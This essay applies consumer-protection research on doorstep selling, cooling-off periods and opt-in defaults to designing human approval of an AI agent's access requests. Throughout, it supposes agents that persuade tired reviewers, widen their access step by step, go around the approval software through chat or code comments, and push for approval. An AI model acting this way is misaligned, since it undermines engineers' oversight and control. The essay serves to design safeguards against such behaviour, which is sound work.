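None of these studies involved people who review AI output, so the rules below are inferences from them. First, all of the agent's requests should pass through one piece of software that rejects any that break the rules. If the agent can also write to the engineer in the team's chat, it can bypass that software, so the retailer should remove its access to the chat.

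The software could deliver requests at set times, such as eleven and three, while the agent continues with work that needs no approval. The engineer would then see the request for write access three hours before the catalogue goes out, instead of at half past five. Related requests would also appear together, making it easier to notice that an agent's access is growing step by step.

Batching requests doesn't reduce their number, however. Reviewing sixty requests at three o'clock could be worse than reviewing sixty over a day, since the testers of Anthropic's coding agent refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on. Each batch therefore needs a maximum size, with any requests over the limit held back or handled by narrower standing permissions.

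Real emergencies will happen, so the retailer should define them in advance by something the software can check, such as a failed checkout page. If the agent can declare its own request urgent, the exception will work like Fuller Brush's card.

**A fixed form.** In place of three paragraphs, the agent would fill in a form like this:

- *Agent and job:* database agent, removing duplicate customer records
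- *Action:* merge 4,100 pairs of records
- *Access:* alter and delete, all customer records
- *Duration:* no end date
- *Can it be undone?* only from a backup; the last one is from Sunday
- *If refused:* customers with duplicate records get two catalogues
- *Evidence:* link to the list of pairs

The first line serves the same function as the seller's duty to identify himself and state his purpose. The form has no place for the repaired sales report, so the favour no longer counts towards the decision. It also drops the phrase "modest extension" and makes "all customer records" and "no end date" hard to miss. The engineer may well respond by granting access to the 4,100 pairs until six o'clock.

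A form leaves the agent much less room to argue, but the agent may still get the facts wrong, so the software should take the access, the duration and the date of the backup from the retailer's own systems. The agent can still choose which pairs to put at the top of its list, so the engineer should open a few pairs at random.

**A first view without the agent's reasons.** For serious requests, the engineer could first see only the action, the access and the duration, and note an answer before reading the agent's reasons. The flyer similarly gave households a day to think before anyone came to the door. But giving fell only when the flyer included a tick-box, so the engineer should be able to refuse on this first screen without opening the rest.

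People like to stay consistent with what they have written down, which helps if their first view is right but also makes a wrong one harder to correct. Calling the first answer provisional and asking what would change it might reduce this problem. The extra step isn't worth the time for minor requests, and engineers would soon click through it.

**An engineer's refusal should close the request**, just as a seller must leave when asked. The magazine salesman wore down Christian White by starting again after each refusal, and a model can produce a new argument in seconds. The agent should be able to ask again only if something on the form has changed, for example if it now requests access to the duplicates alone.

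The engineer would often have preferred this narrower request from the start. But it looks smaller than it is when it comes straight after a large one, as Hoeppner observed of doorstep sales. Holding it for the next batch would weaken the comparison. The software should also keep a refused request from going to a colleague who hasn't seen the refusal. Otherwise the retailer's requests will move to other reviewers, just as sales calls seem to have moved to people who weren't on the do-not-call register. If the refusal was a mistake, the engineer can reopen the request.

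**Requests the agent may never make.** Some bans on doorstep selling apply to a product regardless of who sells it. The retailer could similarly keep a short list of things the agent may never request, such as permission to delete backups or read payment details. If a job needs one of these, a person has to propose it. This is the bluntest of the five rules, but it is probably the most reliable for a few disastrous actions because no tired engineer has to make the decision.

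### When the reviewer needs an explanation

One objection to these limits is that they withhold information. The agent may know something important that has no field on the form. For example, two departments may be about to merge their mailing lists, which would make the duplicates much harder to separate later. An engineer who doesn't know this may refuse a request that deserved approval.

Experience with sales restrictions gives the objection some support. *Barriers and facilitators to the uptake of new medicines into clinical practice* (2021), a systematic review, found that new medicines came into use more slowly and less widely where institutions or regulators restricted drug marketing. That is a loss if the new medicines are better than the old ones and a gain if they are only more expensive. Colette DeJong and R. Adams Dudley, in an editorial on the study by Larkin and colleagues,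 warned that restricting sales visits is risky unless something replaces the education about new drugs that the visits provide (quoted in Psychiatric News, 2017).

The do-not-call register may also have raised telephone customers' bills. Beard and Abernethy (2005), in *Consumer prices and the Federal Trade Commission's "do-not-call" program*, estimated that it would cost the average American household $19 to $39 a year in higher long-distance charges, because rival companies could no longer call with cheaper offers. They called their findings speculative, and some of their evidence came from a telephone company that relied on such calls, but the mechanism is plausible.

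The best approach is for the agent to give its reasons only when the reviewing engineer asks for them. Consumer law already distinguishes between requested and unrequested sales pitches. The American do-not-call rules, for example, allow a company to call a registered person who has made an enquiry within the previous three months. If the agent waits to be asked, the engineer decides what to find out, and the agent no longer chooses which facts come first.

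Asking the agent questions is also risky, because models persuade better in conversation than in a single message, and challenging them can lead them to argue more, as the Boston consultants found. The agent's reply should therefore be short, stick to the question and point to something the engineer can check. If the engineer asks how the agent identified the duplicates, the agent should give the matching rule and a sample of the pairs, without bringing up the catalogue. Where the retailer's own records can answer the question, the engineer should look there first.

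The agent also mustn't prompt the engineer to ask it questions. If it wrote "ask me what happens if this waits until tomorrow" and the engineer did, the question would be an invitation the agent had solicited, like the signed card.

The rule's weakness is that a tired engineer may not ask anything. The form should therefore include from the start any facts that could change the decision on a serious request, such as the age of the backup. The questions engineers do ask are a good guide to what else to include. If they ask about order histories every week, the retailer should add a line for this.

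## Letting the reviewer undo an approval within a cooling-off period

Even with limits on its requests, the agent will sometimes get an approval it shouldn't have. The best-known remedy for a bad purchase is the cooling-off period, and the retailer could copy it by letting engineers take back an approval within a few days. But few buyers use their right to cancel, and some sellers have turned it to their advantage. If the retailer copies the rule unchanged, it can expect much the same result.

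### The right to cancel in the United States, the EU and Australia

The American rule covers sales of $25 or more in the buyer's home. Buyers can cancel without giving a reason until midnight on the third business day after the sale. According to Consumer Affairs Victoria's *Cooling-off periods in Victoria* (2009), a study by an Australian state's consumer agency, the seller must tell buyers about this right at the time of the sale and give them a contract and two copies of a cancellation form. The contract must be in the language used for the sales pitch. If the buyer cancels, the seller has ten days to return the money.

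An EU directive from 2011 gives buyers 14 days to cancel purchases made at home, by phone or online. For goods, the period runs from delivery. Sellers must explain the right to cancel and supply a cancellation form. If they don't mention the right, it lasts up to twelve months longer.

Australian door-to-door sellers must write out a contract on the spot and leave a copy, according to the Queensland Law Handbook (2025). Buyers then have ten business days to cancel, orally or in writing, and up to three months in some cases. Victoria's earlier law extended this period to three months if the seller had broken the rules on the time and length of visits, and to six months if the contract didn't mention the right to cancel. A seller who broke the rules could therefore lose the sale months later, even if no official took action.

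The lengths themselves have little research behind them. Sovern found that American lawmakers settled on three days largely by feel.

### How often buyers cancel

In 2010 Sovern's assistants telephoned 1,875 American businesses, mostly home improvement contractors. Of the 200 that answered questions, 155 gave customers written notice of a right to cancel. Of these 155, 35% said that buyers never cancelled in time, and another 29% said that fewer than 1% did. Telling buyers about the right aloud seemed to make them more likely to use it. Among sellers who gave only the written notice, 53% said buyers never cancelled, compared with 27% of those who also mentioned the right aloud.

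The sellers chose whether to mention the right to cancel, so the two groups may differ in other ways. The most aggressive sellers may also have declined to answer. But at least one seller did not mention it because "psychologically you may induce a cancellation".

Two surveys for the FTC in 1981 also found that consumers rarely used the right to cancel. One covered more than 1,400 consumers, and none of those who had bought from a direct seller had used the right. In the other, executives of direct-selling companies estimated that customers cancelled 0.3% of contracts within three days.

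The Victorian study, by contrast, found that people did use their right to cancel. Its interviewers telephoned 1,500 adults in 2008. About four in ten had bought something with a cooling-off period in the previous two years, and nearly one in five of those buyers (8% of all the adults) had cancelled such a purchase in time. The share of contracts cancelled is probably lower, since many people sign several contracts in two years.

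Of the people who cancelled, half had bought through a telemarketing call and 30% at the door, while 6% had bought a house and 3% a used car. Nobody had cancelled a building contract or a place in a retirement village. Those purchases take weeks of quotes and paperwork, and people with doubts drop out before signing. Builders estimate that 20% to 25% do.

Of the people who cancelled, 59% were cancelling gas or electricity contracts. These contracts are probably easier to cancel than most purchases, because the buyer can stay with the old supplier, which wants to keep the customer. One woman in the study rang her existing supplier a few days after signing with a doorstep salesman, and cancelled when it beat the new offer.

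Other cases suggest that cancellation can be very common when sellers draw attention to it, so a low cancellation rate is poor evidence that buyers are content. A company that sold wealth-building courses at free seminars told the Victorian researchers that it had promoted its refund offer only once, and that about 70% of buyers had asked for their money back. Timeshares, which give people the use of a holiday property for part of each year, may be similar. Consumer Affairs Victoria cites a parliamentary report on a survey in which twice as many people were likely to cancel when the notice of their right was prominent.

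### Why most buyers don't cancel

Among Victorian buyers, 24% had second thoughts about their purchase. The figure was 37% for doorstep sales and 49% for telemarketing. When interviewers asked dissatisfied buyers why they hadn't cancelled, the most common answer (23%) was that the period had already ended. Another 16% hadn't thought of it, and 9% said it seemed too hard.

Some buyers run out of time because they can't judge a product until they have used it. In one of the 1981 surveys, 82% of buyers received their goods only after the three days had passed. A Victorian couple who paid about $8,000 for a children's learning programme had ten days to cancel, but the children lost interest after that period had ended. The mother said she would have felt uncomfortable sending it back without giving it a proper try.

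Ownership is another reason. Experimenters randomly gave people either a coffee mug or a chocolate bar, then offered to swap. About nine in ten kept what they had. Psychologists call this the endowment effect, and it can start before people receive the item. In another experiment, people who held a coupon for one restaurant came to prefer that restaurant. Buyers also tend to underestimate the effect in advance, so someone who signs with the idea of cancelling later may be surprised by how much they want to keep what they bought.

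People also defend decisions they have made. Sovern cites studies of racegoers whose confidence in a horse rose once they had picked it, although they had learned nothing new. Cancelling means admitting a mistake, sometimes to a salesperson who will ask for reasons. A Victorian mother who had bought a $6,000 education package argued with her husband about it throughout the cooling-off period. The couple kept the package because they were embarrassed and afraid of more pressure.

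Cancelling also takes some effort, even if the seller puts no obstacles in the way. People expect to have more free time next week than today, so they put it off and miss the deadline.

These habits can't explain everything. Sovern's figures suggest that it matters whether the seller tells buyers aloud that they can cancel, which it wouldn't if nobody could overcome the habits. A third of Victorian buyers didn't know when they bought that they could cancel.

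The people who did cancel seem to have done so mainly because they learned something. Of these, 53% said the contract was of no benefit to them or that they had found a better deal, and 35% felt the seller had misled them or described the product badly. Only 12% mentioned pressure from the salesperson. Time seems to help most when buyers use it to check what they were told, whereas lawmakers expected the effect of the sales pitch to wear off by itself.

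### "You can always cancel"

The right to cancel can also make people more willing to sign. A Victorian dating agency told the researchers that the right "definitely helps them commit". In Sovern's survey, 31% of sellers thought the right made buyers more willing to buy, while 58% didn't. Paul Harrison of Deakin University told The New Daily (2016) that sellers learn in training to use the right, and that people in his study almost never cancelled.

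At a telecommunications company in Victoria, 20% of customers cancelled while its sales teams were using the cooling-off right as an enticement. After the company told the teams to stop, the rate fell to 5%. The reassurance that they could cancel had apparently persuaded many people to sign before they had made up their minds.

Sellers can also make buyers less likely to cancel after signing. Some have customers fill in their own contracts, as Cialdini described, and others ask buyers to give up the right to cancel. Some used-car dealers in Victoria had customers sign a waiver in 30% to 40% of sales, usually when they came to collect the car and wanted to drive it home. One dating agency had clients who looked likely to change their minds sign a request to start work at once, which let it keep a $1,000 joining fee.

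An unused right to cancel can even help the seller in a dispute. When a borrower sued the American lender First Alliance, the company defended itself in the press by pointing out that the borrower had two chances to cancel.

An AI agent can offer the same reassurance by adding "this can be rolled back at any time" to its request. That may be true, and being reversible is a good reason to approve some requests more quickly. But the reassurance may also make the engineer less careful, and any mistake will then stand unless someone looks again. The retailer's software, rather than the agent, should therefore show on the request form whether the action is reversible, until when, and who, if anyone, is responsible for checking it.

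### Whether an unused right deters bad selling

The main argument for cooling-off periods is that they impose little burden and may improve sellers' behaviour even if few customers cancel. A salesman who knows customers can change their minds has less reason to bully them into signing, so a low cancellation rate could be a sign that the rule is working.

The first half of this defence is well supported. By 2010, 83% of the sellers who answered Sovern's question on costs said the right to cancel had cost them nothing or very little, although a lawyer for Amway, a direct-selling company, had warned the Senate in the 1960s of the "total destruction of our industry". But the right costs little partly because so few people use it, and a check that people did carry out would cost more.

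The evidence that cooling-off periods deter dishonest sellers is weaker. Officials in several American states told the FTC in the early 1970s that complaints had fallen sharply after their states introduced them. But a witness from Michigan, which had one, reported that only seven of 68 people who complained about doorstep sales had tried to cancel within three business days. Sovern doubts that dishonest sellers worry much about cancellations, because they are rare.

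The ACCC's July 2026 review makes the defence harder to accept. Australians have ten business days to cancel, more than three times as long as Americans. Yet about 40% of surveyed people who had bought from an uninvited seller in the previous two years had regretted it, and more than 60% had experienced problems with their purchase. Two-thirds of respondents had felt pressured. The survey had no comparison group without a right to cancel, so the right may deter some bad selling, but a great deal remains.

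Many sellers also failed to give buyers the information they need to use their right to cancel. According to buyers, only 63% of salespeople told them about the cooling-off period, and 54% gave them a written copy of the agreement. Salespeople also often ignored Do Not Knock stickers. A company that breaks these rules faces a maximum penalty of A$50,000.

The ACCC recommends higher penalties and replacing the cooling-off period with opt-in confirmation, so that a sale lapses unless the buyer confirms it. This did not satisfy the consumer groups that had called for a ban on unsolicited selling. The Consumer Action Law Centre objects that confirmation would still depend on salespeople with a history of breaking the law, and Energy Consumers Australia's *Statement in response to ACCC unsolicited selling and lead generation report* (2026) describes pressure and rule-breaking as still common in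 household energy sales. The ACCC answers that its approach keeps this way of buying open to the minority who value it. Most respondents (80%) agreed that unsolicited selling rarely gives them useful information or offers.

The consumer groups' objection matters less for AI review because the retailer's own software can record each approval, start the cooling-off period and notify the person who has to check, all without the agent's cooperation. The finding on regret is more relevant to the retailer because it suggests that people can make many bad decisions even when they have the right to undo them.

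### Making someone look again

A rollback window is a period in which the retailer can reverse an approved action and restore what was there before. If the retailer only adds an "undo" button, its engineer will be in roughly the same position as the buyer, because by the next morning there will be new requests to deal with and nothing to remind the engineer of the previous day's merge. Managers could also easily point to the unused button and blame the engineer, as First Alliance blamed its borrower.

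The retailer should therefore make the second look part of somebody's job, with a set time for it. This deals with forgetting and most of the effort, two problems that the law leaves to the buyer. The engineer who approved the merge may still want to defend that decision, so a colleague who didn't approve it is a better choice. In a small team where the same engineer has to do it, the retailer could ask them to find three bad merges instead of confirming that all is well.

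The second look should also include new information, since that is what led most Victorian buyers to cancel. The software could pick 40 of the 4,100 merged pairs at random and show the records before and after, together with any customer complaints since. The colleague can then see if, for example, two people called Maria Santos with different birthdays now share one account. A sample of 40 will probably miss an error that affects only a few pairs, so the software should also show suspicious pairs, such as those with different birthdays or phone numbers.

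This check should not include the agent's own account of how the merge went, and the agent should not be allowed to argue against a reversal. One dating agency in Victoria phoned clients who wanted to cancel and persuaded two out of three to stay. An agent could try to talk a reviewer out of a reversal within seconds.

Timing is harder to get right. There may be nothing to see yet if the check comes too early, as with the buyers whose goods arrived after the three days, but the error will have spread if it comes too late. For the merge, a sensible start would be to check an hour after it finishes and again the next afternoon, when customers have had time to notice mistakes.

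Reviewers can't take a second look at every approval. With sixty requests a day, that would double their work and tire them. The retailer could limit second looks to approvals that change many records or affect customers, plus a small random sample of the rest.

Two details of consumer law are worth copying. The first is the longer cooling-off period for sales in which the seller broke the rules. If the agent reached the engineer through the team's chat instead of the approval system, the retailer could keep that approval reversible for longer and check it automatically. The second is a limit on waivers. Victorian home buyers can give up their cooling-off period only after getting legal advice, because people under pressure sign waivers as readily as they sign contracts. Similarly, an engineer hurrying to meet the six o'clock deadline should need a colleague's agreement to cancel the second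 look.

### Which of the agent's actions can be undone

Consumer law excludes from the right to cancel some purchases that sellers can't sensibly take back. British rules on distance selling excluded fresh flowers and opened computer software. When the FTC asked for comments on its own cooling-off rule in 2009, the only merchant to object sold fresh fish. The company complained that several weeks would pass before it could collect a cancelled order.

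Cancelling a contract doesn't always undo its consequences. European critics of cooling-off periods for loans pointed out that a borrower who cancels a car loan may still have to pay for the car. Similarly, an engineer who withdraws the agent's write access stops further changes but doesn't undo the ones the agent has already made.

The retailer therefore has to ask what it can reverse for each action the agent might take, as in this table.

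| Action | Can the retailer undo it? | Use of a rollback window |
|---|---|---|
| Merge duplicates and keep the original records | Yes, while it has the originals | High |
| Merge duplicates with only Sunday's backup | Partly; restoring the backup wipes out every order since Sunday | Low, and lower each day |
| Change other customer records | Yes, if a log holds the old values | High with a log, otherwise low |
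| Change delivery addresses | Only until the parcels leave | A few hours at most |
| Email customers | No; it can only send a correction | None |
| Send customer data to an outside company | No | None |
| Delete the backups | No | None, and other actions become harder to undo |

The first two rows describe the same merge and differ only in whether the retailer kept the originals, which takes a little storage space. The engineer could make keeping them a condition of approval, and the software could block the merge until the copies exist. Somebody should also try restoring a few records beforehand, because a backup may be incomplete or unreadable.

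A merge gets harder to undo over time, even when the retailer has good copies of the original records. If two different customers now share a record, new orders from both will go into it, and after a week someone will have to work out who bought what. Once the catalogue has gone out at six, splitting the record will correct the database, but one of the two customers will still not have received a catalogue. An early check is therefore more useful than a long cooling-off period, although the retailer should keep the originals for some weeks in case a customer reports an error late.

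## Delaying approval and requiring a fresh confirmation

When an action can't be undone, the protection has to come before the approval takes effect. Consumer law offers two ways to do this. A deferral period is a compulsory wait, and with opt-in confirmation the answer is no unless the person confirms.

Lawmakers often combine the two, but they work differently. The wait gives people time to calm down and check the facts, while the default settles what happens to requests that nobody comes back to. Suppose the retailer's software holds the engineer's approval until nine the next morning and then grants write access automatically. That is a wait with a default of yes, so an engineer who forgets about the request has approved it. If the software instead asks the engineer to confirm ten minutes later and drops the request if no answer comes, the default is no and there is almost no wait.

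### Britain's two-day pause on gap insurance

The best evidence on waiting comes from insurance sold by British car dealers. Guaranteed asset protection (GAP) insurance covers the shortfall when a car is stolen or written off and the motor insurer pays less than the driver paid for the car or still owes on it. In 2014 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Britain's financial regulator, found that dealers' customers got back only about £10 in claims for every £100 they paid for this insurance. Of these customers, 59% hadn't thought about buying it until the day they bought it.

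From September 2015, dealers could introduce the insurance but had to wait two clear days before closing the sale. A customer who wanted it sooner could contact the dealer and complete the purchase a day after hearing about it. Dealers also had to tell customers in writing, among other things, that other companies sold the same kind of cover.

Brauner, Charles and colleagues (2018), in *An evaluation of our guaranteed asset protection insurance intervention*, measured the rule's effect for the FCA. They collected sales records from 41 firms for the two years before the rule and the two years after it. Comparing only these two periods would have been misleading, because more people were buying cars on credit, which makes gap insurance more attractive. The researchers therefore also looked at wheel cover, an insurance for tyres and alloy wheels that the rule didn't affect. Sales of the two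 products had followed similar trends until 2015, and the researchers assumed they would have continued to do so without the rule. They estimated the rule's effect as the change in gap insurance sales minus the change in wheel cover sales, a method called difference-in-differences.

By this measure, dealers sold 19% fewer policies than they would have without the rule, with a margin of error from 16% to 23%. The raw figures understate this effect. Dealers' annual sales fell 6% at first, from 1,012,000 to 946,000, and a year later were 2% below their old level.

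Most of the customers who dropped out seem to have bought no gap insurance at all. Sales by separate companies rose from 61,000 to 85,000 a year, which accounts for at most 13% of the sales that dealers lost. The FCA had expected about 70% to move. The researchers cautiously estimate that the rule lowered dealers' prices by only 2% to 3%. In the year after the rule, a policy cost an average of £379 from a dealer and £176 from a separate company.

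Customers did make more effort. In a 2018 survey of 1,000 car buyers, 45% of those who bought the insurance from a dealer had shopped around, compared with 17% in 2014. The two surveys recruited people differently, so the exact increase is uncertain, but a gap that large is probably real. Salespeople also had less influence. In 2014, 78% of dealers' customers said the salesperson had convinced them, while in 2018, 32% gave this as a reason for their choice.

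Brauner and colleagues estimate the benefit to consumers at £26 million to £28 million a year. Firms paid £5 million to £8 million to introduce the changes and about £1 million a year after that. The estimated benefit assumes that a fifth of dealers' customers had been buying insurance they didn't need. Even with that assumption, the FCA had forecast a gain to consumers at least twice as large in percentage terms. It had also expected dealers' sales to fall by as much as 32.5%. The FCA was evaluating its own work, but it did publish the forecasts it had missed.

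The sales figures can't show whether the people who dropped out were better off without the insurance. Some may have wanted the cover and never gone back for it. The share of dealers' policies that led to a claim in the first year rose from 0.7% to 0.9%, as one would expect if the people who dropped out had needed the insurance least. But this is weak evidence, because payouts as a share of premiums had already been rising before the rule. The retailer would face the same question, since a fifth fewer approvals is an improvement only if most of the lost ones would have been wrongful.

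It is also unclear how much of the effect came from the wait, because the duty to provide information started on the same day. Customers who bought from a dealer were more likely to find the dealer's information useful (88%) than the time to think (76%). Among those who considered the insurance and decided against it, 79% found the time useful, compared with 70% for the information.

Despite the required wait, 63% of dealers' customers believed the sale had closed on the day they first heard about the insurance. Some dealers may have ignored the rule, or customers may have remembered when they decided to buy rather than when the sale went through. If customers misremembered, many of them probably didn't use the wait to reconsider. About half had decided to buy the insurance before they bought the car.

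The wait also did not improve the insurance itself. In 2024, insurers halted sales of gap insurance after the FCA objected that it was still poor value. Similarly, if an agent requests access to every customer record when it needs only the duplicates, delaying approval does not reduce the access it requests, so a delay has to be combined with a narrower request.

### What happens when nobody acts

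The clearest evidence on defaults comes from a fraud run by Suntasia, an American telemarketing company, between 2000 and 2007. Its callers pretended to be the customer's bank and offered free gifts. They read out the first nine digits from the bottom of the customer's cheque, which are public because they identify the bank, and asked the customer to "verify" the rest. Suntasia then charged the account every month for practically worthless subscriptions. Customers lost $239 on average.

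The FTC sued in 2007, and the court had to decide what to do about people who were still paying. The FTC wanted to cancel every subscription unless the customer asked to keep it, while Suntasia wanted every subscription to continue unless the customer cancelled. As a compromise, the court kept people who had joined before February 2007 subscribed unless they phoned or posted a form to cancel, and ended the subscriptions of people who had joined later unless they phoned or posted a form to stay. Both groups received nearly identical five-paragraph letters.

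Letzler, Sandler and colleagues (2017) found in *Knowing when to Quit* that 99.8% of customers got out when cancellation was the default. The share was 63.4 percentage points lower among customers who had to act to cancel. Those customers had joined earlier and put up with the charges for longer, so they may have been less attentive, but this can hardly explain such a large difference.

The letter also helped some people more than others. In an article for LSE Business Review, Ania Jaroszewicz, one of the researchers, reports that before the lawsuit, people in poorer, less educated neighbourhoods were more likely than others to cancel. Once cancelling depended on a complicated letter, they were 6.5 points less likely to do it. Among people who review AI output, the comparable group is probably those with too little time to read, whatever their education.

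The case was unusually easy in one respect, because almost nobody had a reason to keep the subscription. Many of an agent's requests deserve approval, and a default of no blocks those too if the engineer doesn't respond. So the 99.8% shows how strong a default is, but not whether it separates good requests from bad ones.

An Australian experiment suggests that contacting people to ask about their decision improves on a silent default. Participants made a choice and could later revise it. One group had to get in touch to change their minds, as in a cooling-off period, and another had to get in touch to confirm. Nobody in either group changed their initial decision. When the researchers contacted a third group and asked them, 30% switched to the alternative. Paul Harrison of Deakin University ran the experiment for a campaign group that wanted opt-in rules, which is a reason for some caution.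 The Consumer Action Law Centre's *New research shows cooling off doesn’t work* (2016) gives only the headline results.

Being asked again seems to have mattered more than having the right to reconsider. The retailer's software should therefore ask somebody to confirm at a set time, and treat a missing answer as a no. The ACCC's proposal for unsolicited sales also defaults to no, but a shopkeeper's customer has no employer who can set aside ten minutes for the decision.

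A good default can also make people careless. Caplin and Martin, in *Defaults and Attention*, argue that when the default is usually a good option, people have less reason to examine the decision and may accept the default without looking. They found this effect in an experiment that measured attention by the time people spent on a decision. An engineer who knows that ignored requests lapse may stop opening them. If many requests are refused this way, the retailer's agent can't do its job.

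### When waiting does harm

Since October 2021, Australia has required a longer pause than Britain's for most add-on insurance, such as screen cover for a new phone. ASIC's *The deferred sales model for add-on insurance* (2021), a guide from the country's financial regulator, explains how it works. The pause starts once the customer has committed to the main purchase and received an official information sheet. For the next four days, selling the insurance is an offence, even if the customer asks to buy it. After that, the sale still doesn't go through unless the customer does something further, so the seller can't take card details at the start and charge the card on the fifth day.

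A four-day wait is too long for some kinds of insurance. Someone who books a flight for tomorrow needs travel cover today, and without it could face a ruinous bill after an accident in a country that lacks suitable healthcare. The Australian Treasury's *Explanatory Statement* (2021) gives this reason for exempting travel insurance, and a similar one for exempting cover on parcels and removals, which people often arrange at short notice. Compulsory injury insurance for drivers is also exempt, and a pause to think is of little use to people who are legally required to buy it.

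Companies can also apply for individual exemptions. Among other things, ASIC considers whether the product has been good value in the past, whether many people would lack enough cover without the exemption, and whether customers understand the product. The same tests suit an agent's requests. A wait does more harm than good if engineers have approved hundreds of requests of one kind, later checks found nothing wrong, and each delay leaves customers without a working website.

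Exemptions tend to last, though. The Australian ones were due to expire in October 2026, but the Australian Treasury's *Exposure draft legislation* (2026) proposed keeping them until 2031. AFIA (2026), a finance industry association, wants them made permanent and warns that people will otherwise go without cover. The Financial Rights Legal Centre (2026), a consumer group, would allow an exemption only where consumers would suffer significant harm without it, and thinks the current ones fail that test. An expiry date at least makes people argue about whether to keep an exemption. The retailer could have its own exemptions expire after six months unless somebody makes the case for them again.

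The Australian rule also makes waiting less disruptive. A hire car customer's commitment dates from the booking, so the four days can be over before the customer picks up the car. When it plans the job, the agent could likewise list the access it expects to need. If it had asked for write access on Monday, the wait would have ended well before the catalogue went out on Wednesday evening.

### How American banks got round a default of no

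A default of "no" can fail even when the law requires it. Until 2010, most American banks let customers overspend with their debit cards and then charged them a fee. At the banks in one official study, the typical card overdraft was about $20 and the typical fee was $27. A rule that took effect that year barred banks from charging for overdrafts on cash withdrawals and one-off card payments unless the customer had signed up for the service. Regulators hoped to repeat the success of workplace pensions, where automatic enrolment had nearly doubled participation at some employers.

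*When Nudges Fail* (Willis, 2013) collected evidence of what happened next. Within months, one large bank had signed up 53% of the customers who used to overdraw ten or more times a year, but only 21% of those who overdrew fewer than four times. The rule was mainly supposed to protect these heavy users. By one estimate, banks' total overdraft fee income fell by less than 15%. Many other customers kept the default. At a group of large banks, only 15% of all accounts had signed up by the end of 2010, although some of these banks were later signing up more than half of their new customers.

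The banks mostly kept to the letter of the law. They stationed staff at cash machines to recommend the service and telephoned frequent overdrafters at home. Some blocked online banking until the customer clicked yes or no. The offers stopped only when the customer said yes. In one survey, almost half of those who had signed up said they did so at least partly to end the marketing.

Confusion also contributed to sign-ups. In the same survey, 60% of those who signed up wanted to avoid a fee for declined card payments, though no such fee existed. In another survey, more than half of the people who had paid a card overdraft fee in the past year didn't believe they had ever agreed to the service.

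People who often run short of money may want an overdraft, but Willis reports that more than 75% of people who had recently overdrawn said they would rather have the payment declined than pay a $35 fee. Some of the survey evidence comes from groups that campaigned against these fees, and what people say they want can differ from what they choose when they pay. But the banks' tactics are hard to explain if customers were eager to sign up anyway.

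### Could an AI agent do the same?

Willis concludes that a default is likely to fail when a party that strongly opposes it can reach the people who decide, the decision is confusing, and those people don't have clear preferences. These conditions can all apply to an agent's requests, though the retailer has more control over them than the regulators had.

An agent has no fees to lose, but if its developers trained it to complete tasks, a lapsed request would often have lowered its score, and the training would have favoured whatever got an answer. The retailer's managers also have a reason to object, because they want the database clean by six. Willis describes a similar default for credit card fees that lenders hardly fought, because other rules had capped the fees and left little to gain. The retailer can likewise reduce the incentive to push for approval by accepting a job as finished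 when the agent has listed the merges it wasn't allowed to make.

The retailer's greatest advantage is its control over access. American regulators couldn't easily stop banks from talking to their own customers, partly because the Constitution protects advertising, but the retailer can cut off its agent completely if it finds every channel. When Sweden introduced private pension accounts, the government ran the selection process and fund companies had no formal part in it. They still advertised heavily, and the most expensive funds were very successful in drawing people away from the cheap default. An agent could use a comment in the code or a note on a shared dashboard in the same way.

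Engineers should be harder to confuse than bank customers. Willis suggests that bank employees probably have overdraft cover only if they want it, whatever the default, because they understand the product. Engineers similarly understand write access. But the agent has more information about this particular job, and an engineer who hasn't opened the records depends on the agent's description of them.

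Clear preferences protect people from both defaults and sales talk. Most couples have decided on their surnames before they apply for a marriage licence, and a form is unlikely to change their minds. But engineers have rarely thought about whether 4,100 merges are worth the risk of losing some order histories. The team can settle such questions before a request arrives, for example by deciding that nobody approves a bulk merge without a tested copy of the originals. The person who confirms can then check the request against that rule.

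### Experiments with delayed AI advice

Experiments on AI-assisted decisions have tested much shorter delays than those in consumer law. In *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), 199 people made decisions about the nutrition of meals with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some participants saw the AI's advice and an explanation straight away. Others had to wait for the advice, ask for it, or give their own answer first. These participants followed wrong advice less often, though still too often. They also gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped the most, so reviewers may press to have a useful delay removed.

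Professionals may react differently. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues studied 19 veterinary radiologists who read X-rays with an AI. Those who had to record a provisional answer before seeing the AI's findings agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. Committing to an answer first seems to have made them both more independent and more stubborn, which would lead them to wrongly approve less AI output but wrongly reject more.

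Both experiments predate today's agents, and neither involved an AI that argued back or waited overnight for an answer. They support the modest conclusion that slowing people down can reduce blind agreement, but that someone who has already given an answer is a poor judge of it. This is a reason to have a second person confirm serious requests, and to arrange this automatically rather than rely on the first reviewer to ask.

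### Which requests should wait

Most requests shouldn't wait. Willis warns that if banks had to ask for consent before every overdraft, they would add a box to each payment and customers would tick it out of habit. An engineer who had to confirm sixty approvals a day would also start confirming them out of habit.

A rough calculation can help the retailer decide when a delay is worthwhile. Suppose one in fifty requests of a certain kind deserves refusal, a wrongful approval costs $20,000, and a check the next morning catches half of these mistakes. On average, the check saves $200 per request. If checking the request and holding up the agent overnight costs $50, the delay is worthwhile. If a mistake costs only $500 to repair, the check saves $5 and the delay isn't worthwhile. The cost of the delay should also include good requests that lapse because nobody answered. The retailer won't know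 these numbers exactly, but even guesses will show which delays are clearly worthwhile and which clearly aren't.

| Request | Wait | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|
| Merge the duplicates and keep the originals | None; a colleague checks afterwards | The request lapses |
| Merge the duplicates with only Sunday's backup | Until somebody has made and tested a new copy | The request lapses |
| Email all customers about a change to their accounts | Until the next morning | The request lapses |
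| Send customer records to an outside company | One full working day | The request lapses |
| Suspend a login that someone is using to steal data | None | The login stays suspended for an hour while the software alerts another engineer |

The last row is the retailer's equivalent of travel insurance. Doing nothing is the dangerous option here, and the action is easy to reverse, so defaulting to no would protect nobody. As with other emergencies, the software, not the agent, should decide which cases belong in this row.

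The second row sets no fixed wait because the time is meant for checking the merge. The persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that time alone does little to correct a false belief. The British customers who shopped around also got information, which helps more than time, and almost 90% of them found it useful. For a merge, the equivalent of shopping around is opening some of the records and asking the people who use them, so the software should give the person confirming a few specific checks to do.

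### Who confirms, and what the agent may do meanwhile

For a moderately important request, the same engineer can confirm the approval the next morning, before the day's other requests arrive. If the action is irreversible, a colleague should confirm it instead. The colleague should review the form without seeing the first engineer's answer, and the action should go ahead only if both approve. If the colleague knows that the engineer has already approved the request, refusing it means contradicting the engineer, which most people would rather not do.

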